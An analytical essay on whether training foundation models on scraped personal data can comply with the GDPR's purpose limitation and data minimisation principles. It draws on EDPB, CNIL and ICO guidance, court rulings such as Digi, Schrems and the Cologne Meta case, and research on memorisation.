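# Purpose limitation and data minimisation under the GDPR, and the training of foundation models

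## The two principles and how foundation models are trained

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), known as the GDPR, governs what companies, public bodies and other organisations may do with information about people. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must decide why it wants personal data before collecting it. Under data minimisation, it may use only the data needed for that purpose. Developers of foundation models, the broadly trained AI models behind chatbots and image generators, gather a large part of the public web before the models' uses are known, and other people come up with many of those uses. If both descriptions are right, nobody can train such a model on scraped personal data without breaching the GDPR.

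Scholars tend to put the point more mildly. In *Generative AI and data protection*, the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) finds the design of large language models "difficult to reconcile with legislation" and regards the quantity of training data as the core unresolved problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies purpose limitation and data minimisation as the principles most often in tension with AI practice, partly because training collections "are larger than any single purpose requires". Whether training is merely hard to reconcile with the two principles or incompatible with them depends on details of the law and of the training process.

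### Personal data, controllers and the text of Article 5

The European Union defined personal data broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name or an identification number can identify someone, and so can a set of details that together point to one individual. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, adopted guidelines on when data stop being personal. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual from it. So a forum post under a nickname can be personal data if the writer mentions their village, job and illness.

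Information can be personal data under the GDPR's definition even if it is public. A blog, an open social media profile and a newspaper report about a named person all contain personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, therefore apply the GDPR to scraping (the automated copying of web pages) whenever the pages contain such data. Public availability matters later, when a controller weighs its own interests against those of the people concerned.

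The controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, and it is responsible for compliance. If a developer hires a firm to scrape data on its written instructions, the developer is normally the controller and the firm a processor. A developer that downloads a ready-made dataset is the controller for its own training. Whoever scraped the data is responsible for the scraping but, in the EDPB's view, not in principle for what others later do with the data. Two organisations that decide the collection criteria together share responsibility. Ruschemeier reads the GDPR as covering any large language model that people in the Union can use, even if its developer is based outside Europe.

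Article 5(1)(b) sets out purpose limitation. A controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and its later uses of the data must not be incompatible with them. The first requirement applies at collection and the second to every later use. A controller can reuse data for a new purpose if the person consents or a specific law provides for it. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires the controller to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It must consider the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people and the safeguards in place. Article 5(1)(b) also treats reuse for scientific or historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible, subject to safeguards.

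Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimisation. Data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", and a controller has to judge necessity against the purposes of the processing.

Data minimisation therefore depends on purpose limitation. A home address is necessary for delivering a parcel but not for counting how many people visited a shop, so without a purpose there is no way to decide whether the address is necessary. A very wide purpose causes a similar difficulty, because almost any text is relevant to a model that should be able to discuss anything, and the principle then excludes almost nothing. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) concludes that a controller may not collect as much data as possible on the ground that it could be useful in the future. The same article points out that machine learning exists to discover patterns nobody anticipated.

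### Legal bases and the three steps of legitimate interests

A controller must comply with the principles in Article 5 and also have a legal basis under Article 6. The six legal bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. A company with a valid legal basis still breaches the GDPR if it collects more personal data than it needs. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance with the principles. To process special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, the controller also needs an exception to the ban in Article 9.

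Consent hardly works for scraped data. It must be specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count. A developer that copies millions of web pages has no relationship with the people on them and mostly cannot tell who they are, and some of those people do not know that their data are online. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to set out what crawlers may copy, but the EDPB states that the absence of such a file does not amount to consent. People may also withdraw consent at any time, but the EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, so a developer would have trouble acting on the withdrawal.

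Private developers therefore mostly rely on legitimate interests. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that this basis can be available for AI models. To rely on it, the controller must pass all three steps of a test.

1. It must pursue a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. An interest is broader than a purpose: it is the benefit that the controller or someone else hopes to get from the processing.
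2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. The controller asks whether the processing would serve the interest at all, and then whether some less intrusive method would serve it equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest. This balancing takes in the sensitivity of the data, the scale of collection, the likely consequences and what people could reasonably expect.

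The second step poses problems for both sides. Ruschemeier suggests that developers could build datasets from donations, effective consent schemes or data they collect themselves, but concedes that none of these would supply the required breadth. The alternatives would mostly raise costs, and Ruschemeier doubts that saving money can count as a legitimate interest.

For the third step, the EDPB says that people can reasonably expect developers to scrape what they upload to an open platform that permits scraping and tells its users so, but not what they upload to one that blocks crawlers and expressly rules out AI training. The Board also considers that the balance may generally favour the developer of a text model who uses only freely accessible pages whose authors have manifestly made the content public, respects copyright reservations, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people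 exercise their rights. Ruschemeier is more sceptical and cites the 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent. The analogy seems imperfect, since Meta was profiling its own known users and a model developer is rarely interested in any particular person, but the judgment does show that a company's business model is not enough by itself to satisfy the balancing test.

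### From web page to model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection made Beam, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Beam is the main example used here of how foundation models are trained. The process begins with crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and stores copies. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, taken from a selected part of Common Crawl and from other suppliers.

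Most personal data enter during collection, which is also when they are easiest to keep out, because a developer can exclude certain kinds of site. This becomes harder as the crawl becomes less selective. A crawler without collection criteria keeps adding whatever it finds, and the EDPB warns that the controller may end up with limited knowledge of what personal data it holds.

Filtering and deduplication come next. Reflection removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents, and then near-copies. It also used rules and small classifiers to discard low-quality pages. Across the English-language and technical web pages, near-copy removal and quality filtering together cut 111 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 9.7 trillion. Developers therefore discard most of what they crawl, but they select pages by how useful the text is for training rather than by whether it is about a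 person. Reflection separately used automated filters to remove or redact categories of personal data that training did not need, and scrubbed sensitive identifying information from all the pre-training data.

With computer code, scientific documents and other languages added, Beam's pre-training corpus came to 13.7 trillion unique tokens, too many for anyone to check by hand. Reflection repeated parts of it, so the model processed 23.8 trillion tokens in all.

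An audit of an older dataset gives some idea of what automated cleaning misses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Its curators had run a face detector over the images so that the download program would blur faces, though anyone downloading the collection can switch the blurring off. The auditors estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. The figures come from a 2023 image dataset, so they are a poor guide to the error rate in a text corpus like Beam's, but at this scale even a good filter leaves many people's data in place.

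A developer may also leave some of the cleaning to a dataset's publisher. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean developer SKT masks personal information in the data it collects itself but uses public datasets as they are, "since their publishers already apply their own PII handling" (PII is personally identifiable information). Under the EDPB's reading, a developer subject to the GDPR that did this would still be the controller of its own training, whatever the publisher had done.

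In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct continuation becomes a little more probable. Beam has about 501 billion weights. The developer does not copy the corpus into the model as a file, and after training the developer cannot find and delete a person's data in the weights as it could delete a row from a database.

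Developers then make the raw model useful through further training, which includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. Personal data can enter again at this stage. Reflection used issues and commit histories from the code-sharing site GitHub, records that commonly contain contributors' names or handles, and other developers train on what users type into their chatbots. Developers can also add output filters at this stage, which stop a model from showing personal data but do not change its weights.

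Finally, the developer releases the model, either through an interface or as downloadable weights, and other organisations adapt it for their own purposes, often using personal data they hold. The EDPB gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on the discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses. Ruschemeier argues that once many third parties can use a model, it becomes difficult, if not impossible, to ensure compatibility with the purposes for which the data were first collected.

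Purposes can also change well before release. The curators of LAION-5B, an image collection that preceded CommonPool, intended it for research and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. Hong and colleagues recount that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of it. When someone found their medical records in the collection and asked for them to be removed, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

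### What may stay in the weights

A model memorises part of its training data when someone can get that part back out of it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a definition that brings out why this matters for privacy. A model has "k-eidetically" memorised a string of text *s* if someone can extract *s* from the model and *s* appears in at most *k* examples *x* of the training data *X*:

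$$|\{x \in X : s \subset x\}| \le k$$

A high *k* is fairly harmless, because a phrase that occurs on a million pages is not secret. The worry is when *k* is low, as with a name and phone number that appeared on two pages.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes associative from extractable memorisation of personal details. Memorisation is associative when a questioner supplies something about a person, typically the name, and recovers other details from the model. It is extractable when a generic request, such as one for a list of phone numbers, produces real numbers without any hint about whose they are.

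The presence of a text in the training data does not guarantee that it will leak, but research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that extractable memorisation increases with model size and with how often a text recurs in that data. Deduplication therefore protects privacy as well as saving computation, though developers partly undo this effect when they repeat their best data. The paper also reports an objection from Luo and colleagues that prompts containing implicit cues inflate estimates of memorisation. For instance, a model that completes a work email address from a name and an employer may only be applying the usual format.

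The law is unsettled on whether a trained model contains personal data. Ruschemeier accepts that it does not if reconstructing the training data from the model is impossible or highly unlikely, but doubts that the popular models meet that standard. Hamburg's data protection authority holds that large language models do not store personal data. Even if Hamburg is right, the developer processed personal data when it collected and cleaned the corpus, so purpose limitation and data minimisation apply to those stages.

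### The argument in premises

For purpose limitation, the argument has two routes to the same conclusion, one through P3 and the other through P4.

- P1. A controller must have a specified and explicit purpose when it collects personal data, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose.
- P2. A developer that scrapes the web for a foundation model collects personal data before anyone can list the model's uses.
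- P3. "Training a general-purpose model" is too open-ended to count as a specified purpose.
- P4. People and websites published the data for other purposes, and training a foundation model is incompatible with those.
- P5. The developer therefore breaches purpose limitation, at collection if P3 is true and by reuse if P4 is true.

For data minimisation, M2 depends on P3, but M3 and M4 together would cause problems for a developer even if P3 were false.

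- M1. A controller may process only the personal data that are necessary for its purpose.
- M2. Without a specified purpose, nobody can show that any given personal data are necessary.
- M3. Even if training a general-purpose model is a specified purpose, it does not need much of the personal data in a scraped corpus.
- M4. Developers do not, and perhaps cannot, remove the unneeded data, either from the corpus before training or from the weights afterwards.
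- M5. The developer therefore breaches data minimisation.

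## Can training a general-purpose model be a specified purpose?

P3 and P4 are separate claims, though people often confuse them. P3 concerns how precisely a developer must state its purpose when it collects data, while P4 concerns whether data gathered for one purpose may be used for another. A hospital that collects records to treat patients has a specific purpose, but it may still not be allowed to train a chatbot on those records.

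### How specific a purpose has to be

The strict reading goes back to the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB. The group was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the wording of the principle has hardly changed since. According to its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), a purpose must be detailed enough to show which kinds of processing fall within it and which do not. Without more detail, phrases such as "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" will usually not be specific enough.

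The detail required depends on the context. A boutique that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers who signed up for it can describe its purpose in a few words. A retailer that sells across Europe and profiles its customers has to explain much more, including the criteria it uses for profiling. A controller may also group related operations under one overall purpose, but it should not choose a broad purpose to cover later activities that are only remotely connected. If a controller states its purpose badly, regulators will work out the real one from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

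On this reading, "training a general-purpose model" looks a lot like "future research", since it doesn't tell people what the model will be for. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, similarly question whether a reference to model training is enough by itself when companies train models on customer data, because people must be able to foresee the nature and extent of the processing.

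France's data protection authority, CNIL, is more permissive. It accepts that developers of general-purpose models cannot list every future application, and lets them list capabilities instead. In the stated purpose, the developer must name the type of system, such as a large language model or an image generator, and the functions it can reasonably foresee. For example, CNIL would accept the development of a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and code, translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and analyse sentiment. It would reject "Development of a generative AI model", which leaves out the capabilities. CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions that the design rules out and the conditions of use.

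The two readings are fairly close. The Working Party objected to "future research" without more detail, and CNIL's list adds some. If a developer scraped the web for the language model just described, a regulator could say that building a face-search engine from the same crawl falls outside the purpose. But CNIL's sample sentence fits nearly every chatbot on the market, so a developer could adopt it with almost no effort. Someone whose forum post is in the corpus would learn little from it about how the model might be used. Like any very wide purpose, it would also hardly limit the data. If CNIL is right, P3 is false and developers can easily satisfy this part of the law, so most of the limits on the data would have to come from data minimisation.

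The UK kept the GDPR's principles when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out provisional views in a 2024 consultation. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* treats compiling a store of scraped data, developing a model and developing an application as three different purposes, even if one company does all three. The ICO warned that developers who give their purpose as "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model" would struggle to show why they need particular kinds of data. It conceded that purposes are harder to define early on, but still expected developers to consider what the model will do and how it could be deployed.

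This separation makes P3 easier to answer. If a law firm builds a contract-drafting tool on someone else's model, the firm must state the tool's purpose, and the model's developer need not have anticipated it. But a developer that later builds its own companion app cannot rely on the purpose it stated for training.

The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, only restate the purpose limitation principle and refer to Opinion 28/2024 for the rest. According to *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft does explain how a developer can word its legitimate interest when the end use of a general-purpose model is still undecided. That suggests the Board does not think an undecided end use necessarily rules out training, although an interest is broader than a purpose.

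### The compatibility test and the Digi ruling

P4 depends on the compatibility test. A controller can skip the test if a specific law covers the reuse, as Article 59 of the AI Act does for certain projects in regulatory sandboxes. The most useful worked example of the test is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a case in the EU's Court of Justice about a Hungarian internet and television provider.

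After a server fault in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker showed the company that he had accessed the data of about 322,000 people, and the Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000).

The Court held that anything a controller does with data after collecting them is further processing, including copying them from one database to another. It then went through the factors in Article 6(4):

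- **Link between the purposes.** Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and copied them to run tests and correct errors. The Court required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" and found one, since errors in the database could disrupt the service customers were paying for.
- **Context.** Customers could expect their provider to use their data in this way.
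- **Nature of the data.** Nothing before the Court indicated that the data were sensitive.
- **Consequences.** Nor was there any sign that the testing itself had harmed subscribers.
- **Safeguards.** The Court saw no sign that these were lacking, but left the Hungarian court to check.

The copying could therefore be compatible. But Digi was not allowed to keep the copy after the tests, because a controller may not store identifiable data for longer than it needs them. The Court gave no weight to Digi's explanation that keeping the copy was an oversight.

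General-purpose training does worse than Digi's tests on the first factor, because Digi was repairing the service for which it had collected the data, while a general-purpose model serves anyone who uses it. The consequences are also a problem, because the Working Party counted uncertain effects as well as harmful ones against compatibility and was wary of large-scale processing that people could not have foreseen.

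Safeguards are more favourable to developers. The Working Party distinguished organisations that want to find trends and correlations from those that want to know about individuals, which would almost always need opt-in consent. For those looking for trends, a lot depends on "functional separation", meaning measures that prevent anyone from using the data to make decisions about the people concerned. Pre-training is mostly a search for trends, since the developer wants the regularities of language rather than information about any particular writer. However, the separation is incomplete if users can extract someone's phone number from the model.

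Controllers can also avoid the test if their reuse counts as scientific research or statistics. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the Board has confirmed this for research and proposed six factors for identifying research. The exception will often be too narrow for commercial developers. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) states that machine learning does not qualify as statistics merely because it uses statistical techniques, since its aim is not to produce aggregate figures for their own sake. For privately funded research, CNIL looks for novelty, creativity, an uncertain outcome, a systematic method and results that others can reproduce or transfer. A published study on training with less data could meet those criteria, but a commercial model built with undisclosed methods probably could not.

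### A laboratory scrapes a public forum

Suppose an AI laboratory scrapes a gardening forum to train a language model. The members posted to exchange advice, and the operator stores their posts to run the forum. P4 depends on the disputed assumption that the laboratory must show that training is compatible with those purposes.

CNIL applies the compatibility test to a controller that reuses data it has already collected. The laboratory is collecting the posts for the first time, for training, so it has no earlier purpose to compare with training. If it downloaded a ready-made dataset instead, it would have to check that the dataset was not manifestly unlawful, for example, that it did not come from a leak. Whoever published the dataset would be responsible for compatibility. This fits the EDPB's view that a scraper and a developer are each responsible for their own processing. It also fits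 Article 6(4), which refers to the relationship "between data subjects and the controller", because a scraper usually has no such relationship.

The opposite reading also has some support. Article 6(4) refers to the purpose "for which the personal data have been collected" without specifying who collected them. Funta and Kohlenz argue that the original collection remains the point of comparison however often the purpose changes, since otherwise a controller could move the benchmark a little with each reuse. They have sales companies in mind, but the same argument could apply to data that pass from company to company. The Working Party also listed processing by a different controller among the effects to consider, although it may have been thinking of a controller that hands its data over. Accounts of CNIL's position also vary. The National Law Review summarises CNIL's recommendations as permitting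 the reuse of online databases only if the reuse is compatible with the original purpose.

*Digi* does not settle the question, because the company was reusing its own records. CNIL's reading seems to fit the text better, and if it is right, P4 fails for direct scraping. The forum members' expectations still matter, but they are weighed in the balancing step of legitimate interests. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* reports that CNIL lets the developer consider whether the posts were public, what kind of site they came from and whether the site restricted scraping.

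The choice of reading matters because incompatible reuse is unlawful, and the Working Party stated explicitly that a controller cannot make it lawful by relying on a new legal basis. In a balancing exercise, by contrast, the fact that people would be surprised is only one consideration, and the developer can offset it with safeguards.

The laboratory may still face the compatibility test later, when it reuses its own corpus. The ICO expects a developer that trains a second model on the same data to consider whether this is compatible with the original purpose of collection. If the laboratory stated its purpose in wording like CNIL's, a successor language model would arguably have the same purpose, and under *Digi* the compatibility test would not apply. A tool for looking up the forum's members would serve a new purpose.

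### A platform trains on its users' old posts

Suppose a social network trains the model on its own users' posts. It collected the posts to run the network, so the compatibility test applies on either reading. The EDPB's scraping guidelines offer little help here because they cover only data from outside the organisation.

Whether a platform needs a compatibility test depends largely on when it told its users about AI training. CNIL requires no test for a use that the controller planned and disclosed when it collected the data, so a platform that announced AI training in 2024 can use later posts without one. It still needs the test for a post from 2012, even if it has since changed its privacy policy, because the user was not told about AI training when posting. The Working Party preferred to look at how people would have understood the original purpose, partly because formally comparing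 the wording encourages controllers to write increasingly legalistic statements.

The result also depends on what the platform trains. A spam filter is fairly close to Digi's test database, since it protects the service people signed up for. A general-purpose chatbot that the company licenses to other businesses has no comparable link to that service. The platform's case is slightly stronger for public posts, which users expected strangers to read, than for private messages.

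However, the platform, unlike a scraper, can notify each user, let people opt out before training starts and leave out children's accounts. The ICO thinks that the assessment may be easier for an organisation that has a direct relationship with the people whose data it uses, and the Working Party accepted that such measures can sometimes compensate for a change of purpose. A platform has an arguable case if it uses only public posts, gives notice in good time and honours objections, but not if it quietly includes private messages.

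A platform that passes the compatibility test may still need to identify a legal basis for the reuse. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, compatible reuse needs no separate legal basis, but CNIL still expects the controller to identify a valid one. Funta and Kohlenz also treat compatibility and a legal basis as separate requirements.

If CNIL is right about scrapers, a stranger can copy a public post from 2012 without any compatibility test, while the platform, which knows the user and could ask them, has to pass one to reuse the same post. This is odd because purpose limitation is supposed to protect people's expectations, and most users would find the stranger's copying at least as surprising as the platform's reuse. This is perhaps the best argument for applying the test to scrapers too.

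### A hospital's model reaches an insurer

The third case comes from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a 2024 preprint that combines philosophy and law. Psychiatric patients give a university hospital voice recordings and anonymised medical records for research into better diagnosis. The hospital trains a model that predicts depression or anxiety from a voice, using methods that leave no personal data in the weights. An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on calls to its hotline to score applicants.

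The GDPR's purpose limitation principle does not prevent the sale, because the principle covers only personal data and the model contains none. The GDPR applies once the insurer scores a caller, but by then the purpose for which the patients gave their data no longer counts, and applicants who need insurance may feel they have to consent. The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a medical research collection, which they say shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

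If the hospital had trained its model carelessly and the weights still contained patients' data, the sale would have to be compatible with research into diagnosis. It almost certainly would not be, given how sensitive the data are and what the insurer wants to do with them. Good anonymisation therefore protects patients' privacy but also removes the legal limit on what others do with the model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose closing this gap by attaching a purpose to the model itself. People could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Anyone training a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would also have to prove why the dataset was first collected and keep to that purpose.

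Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also propose that, before training, the developer should assess what others might do with the model, including uses the developer does not intend. If some of these uses were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. It would then need a supervisory authority's permission to publish the weights. The authority could instead insist on "hosted access", where the model stays with the developer and outsiders send it queries. The developer could then turn away anyone whose purpose did not fit. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote before the final text of the AI Act was public, and they criticised the draft for regulating high-risk uses but not the transfer of a model from one user to another.

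This looks workable for the hospital because it has one dataset and one reason for collecting it. But specificity is again a problem, since the example given of a model's purpose, "medical care", is hardly narrower than "marketing". A much narrower purpose might stop another hospital from adapting the model to a different illness.

A foundation model trained on scraped data could not comply with the proposal as worded. Its corpus contains obituaries, job advertisements, court reports and forum posts, which people published for different reasons, so there is no single original purpose that the model could share. Reflection also could not have proved the original purpose of every web page it used for Beam. In some passages Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier require only compatible purposes, but a developer would still have to assess every kind of source.

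The developer might reply that it collected the pages itself, for the purpose of building a general-purpose model. It would then comply without effort, because scoring insurance applicants is one of the many uses of such a model. The purpose limitation rule would be either impossible to satisfy or too loose to restrict anything.

The procedural half of the proposal is more promising for foundation models. A developer could register its model, state which uses are off limits and enforce those limits through hosted access. CNIL's recommendation to name functions excluded by design is a partial step towards this. The limits are harder to enforce when the weights can be downloaded. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that distribution is difficult to control once a model is public, so they want the authority to decide before release.

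*GDPR & AI*, an unsigned industry policy paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recommends that regulators recognise "developing and building a general purpose AI model" as a legitimate purpose in itself, subject to appropriate safeguards. It argues that users determine a model's applications after training, and that a narrow reading of purpose limitation would keep useful applications from emerging in Europe.

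The point about users is correct, and CNIL already allows for it. But a purpose has to be specified as well as legitimate, and the paper mostly defends its legitimacy. It relies on a "clear legitimate interest" in developing such models, whereas CNIL warns in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* against confusing an interest with a purpose. The recommendation would also save developers very little work, since they would only avoid listing capabilities, and regulators would lose a written statement they could use to check what the developer later does.

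According to the same paper, the most effective safeguards belong in the applications built on a model. That may be true of a chatbot whose operator wants to avoid leaking personal data. But in the hospital case, the application belongs to the insurer, which bought the model to make the predictions that a safeguard would have to block.

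## How much personal data does training need?

According to M3, training a general-purpose model does not need much of the personal data in a scraped corpus. Testing this claim requires deciding whether the dataset as a whole must be necessary or each record in it. Article 5(1)(c) does not specify which.

### The dataset or the record

Take a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, of which 1% contain personal data. That is 100 billion tokens, or 500 million records of 200 tokens each. If the developer deletes one record, the corpus shrinks by one part in fifty billion, and no test could detect the difference in the model. The same goes for each of the others. But if the developer deletes all 500 million, the model may lose most of the biographies, news reports and conversations it could have learned from. Let *V(D)* be the performance of a model trained on dataset *D*, and *P* the personal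 records in it. Then it may be that

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{r\}) \approx 0 \ \text{ for every } r \in P, \quad \text{while} \quad V(D) - V(D \setminus P) \gg 0$$

Testing whether each record is necessary would exclude every personal record, while testing only whether the dataset as a whole is necessary could let them all in. Neither test seems right. A pollster surveying 1,000 people needs respondents, even though the result would be much the same without any one of them, but that need does not justify asking for their bank details.

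It makes more sense to ask about classes of data, such as forum posts, court reports or phone numbers. The answer depends on how the developer removes them. Suppose personal details make up 1% of the tokens in the hypothetical corpus and are spread thinly, with 20 on each affected page of 1,000 tokens, so that they appear on half of all pages. Dropping those pages would remove half the corpus, while redacting the personal details would remove 1%.

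### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers a request from the Irish data protection authority, Meta's lead supervisor in the EU. National authorities had no common position on AI models, and Meta had told the Irish authority in March 2024 that it planned to train on its users' posts. In September the authority asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, how controllers can justify relying on legitimate interests when developing and deploying a model, and what happens if the developer processed the data unlawfully.

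The Board ties the necessity step of the legitimate interests test to data minimisation. If a developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. Otherwise, authorities should check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate and whether a less intrusive method would work. Safeguards that make people harder to identify count in the developer's favour, even if they fall short of anonymisation. Personal data may also be necessary to correct bias, if the developer has specified that purpose and other data would not be enough.

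The Board writes that a less intrusive method should achieve the purpose "just as effectively". But in a footnote it quotes an Advocate General's advice to the Court of Justice in *Huber*, a 2008 case about a central German register of foreign residents, that an alternative need only "perform adequately". Most ways of protecting privacy reduce a model's performance somewhat. Under the first standard, any measurable loss would excuse the developer from using them, while under the second, a slightly worse model might be good enough.

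In the balancing step, authorities may also count benefits to the people whose data the developer uses. A sentence in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that those people can expect AI training. If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards:

- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, which the Board thinks may suit language models particularly well
- waiting between collection and training, so that people have time to exercise their rights
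- offering an unconditional opt-out
- erasing data on request where the GDPR would not require it.

Measures that the GDPR already requires, including those needed for data minimisation, do not count in the developer's favour in this balance. For example, if minimisation requires a filter for phone numbers, the developer cannot also count that filter as an extra safeguard.

The EDPB holds that a trained model can contain personal data. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a public model needs more testing than one that only employees can access. If a model passes a test against known attacks, that is evidence only that it resists those attacks.

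The Board distinguishes three situations in which a developer trained a model without a valid legal basis:

1. The model contains personal data and the same developer deploys it. Authorities decide case by case how far the original breach affects deployment. If the developer relies on legitimate interests again, the breach counts in the assessment.
2. The model contains personal data and another organisation deploys it. That organisation should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach.
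3. The developer has made the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR does not apply to operating the model, and the original breach does not affect the lawfulness of processing new data from users.

In each case, authorities can still act against the original training. They can fine the developer and order it to delete part of the dataset or, if proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. A developer that collected unnecessary data could face these measures too, because it can rely on legitimate interests only if the processing is necessary.

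### What the scraping guidelines add

The EDPB's scraping guidelines, still a consultation draft, confirm that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. They also list steps for developers to follow. Before scraping, a developer should assess what data it needs, consider synthetic data, set precise collection criteria and exclude sites used mainly by minors. It should filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions and locations. During and after collection, it should use pattern filters to catch phone and social security numbers, and pseudonymise or anonymise the rest where feasible.

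These tasks concern classes of data and kinds of website. The Board tells controllers to consider the "dataset as a whole", but only when they decide whether informing everyone individually would take disproportionate effort. This gives little support for judging necessity across the whole dataset.

In its 2023 judgment against Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a controller collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9's ban on processing special categories of data covers the entire set, even if only one item is sensitive. Almost any large crawl would fall under the ban on this reading. The draft proposes a way to avoid this result based on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling about search engines, in which the Court applied the ban only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer could use this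 reasoning if its processing is relevantly similar to a search engine's and it collects sensitive data only incidentally. It would also have to filter the data, delete any sensitive data it finds and prevent extraction from the model.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the Board for acknowledging that controllers may know little about their data and that it is hard to make a model unlearn it, but objects that the Board does not always adjust its requirements to reflect these limits. The recommended data inventory seems a fair example, since a developer that crawls the web without selection criteria would struggle to compile one in advance.

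### *Schrems* and the Cologne ruling

The Court of Justice applied data minimisation strictly in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024. The privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had complained that Meta used data from Facebook and from other websites and apps to personalise advertising. The Court held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It did not require Meta to justify its use of each item of data. A developer that collects decades of web pages without distinguishing between them is open to a similar objection, although it is not building profiles of the people mentioned in those pages.

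German judges were more lenient about AI training. In May 2025, heise online's *Urgent decision* reports, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an injunction against Meta, which was about to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The association argued that anonymised or synthetic data would be enough, as would users' conversations with Meta's AI, and that Meta had to prove that every data point was necessary.

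The court refused the injunction and found no less intrusive means that would be equally effective. The law firm Loschelder (2025) quotes the court's view that training undoubtedly requires large amounts of data, which cannot be reliably and fully anonymised. The court thought scraping other websites would be more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards would not apply, and less suitable for teaching a model regional customs. It reasoned that judges may not set conditions nobody could meet, such as proving necessity point by point, because the EDPB accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for training. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court also relied on the AI Act's recognition that developers train large generative models on "huge amounts of text, images, videos and other data".

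The ruling is a fairly weak precedent on necessity. The judges made only a summary assessment, in which Meta had to show that its account was more likely than not. They thought users could reasonably expect AI training only for posts made since 26 June 2024, but they let Meta use older posts too. Pesch (2025) criticises the court in *AI hot mess* for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and for not considering that Llama, the model in question, is a foundation model with open-ended uses.

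Pesch also doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether social media data would improve Llama substantially. This doubt concerns the first part of the necessity test, whether the processing serves the purpose at all. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had suggested training on one platform's data first, and that Meta had called this impossible. Such a trial would have provided some of the missing evidence.

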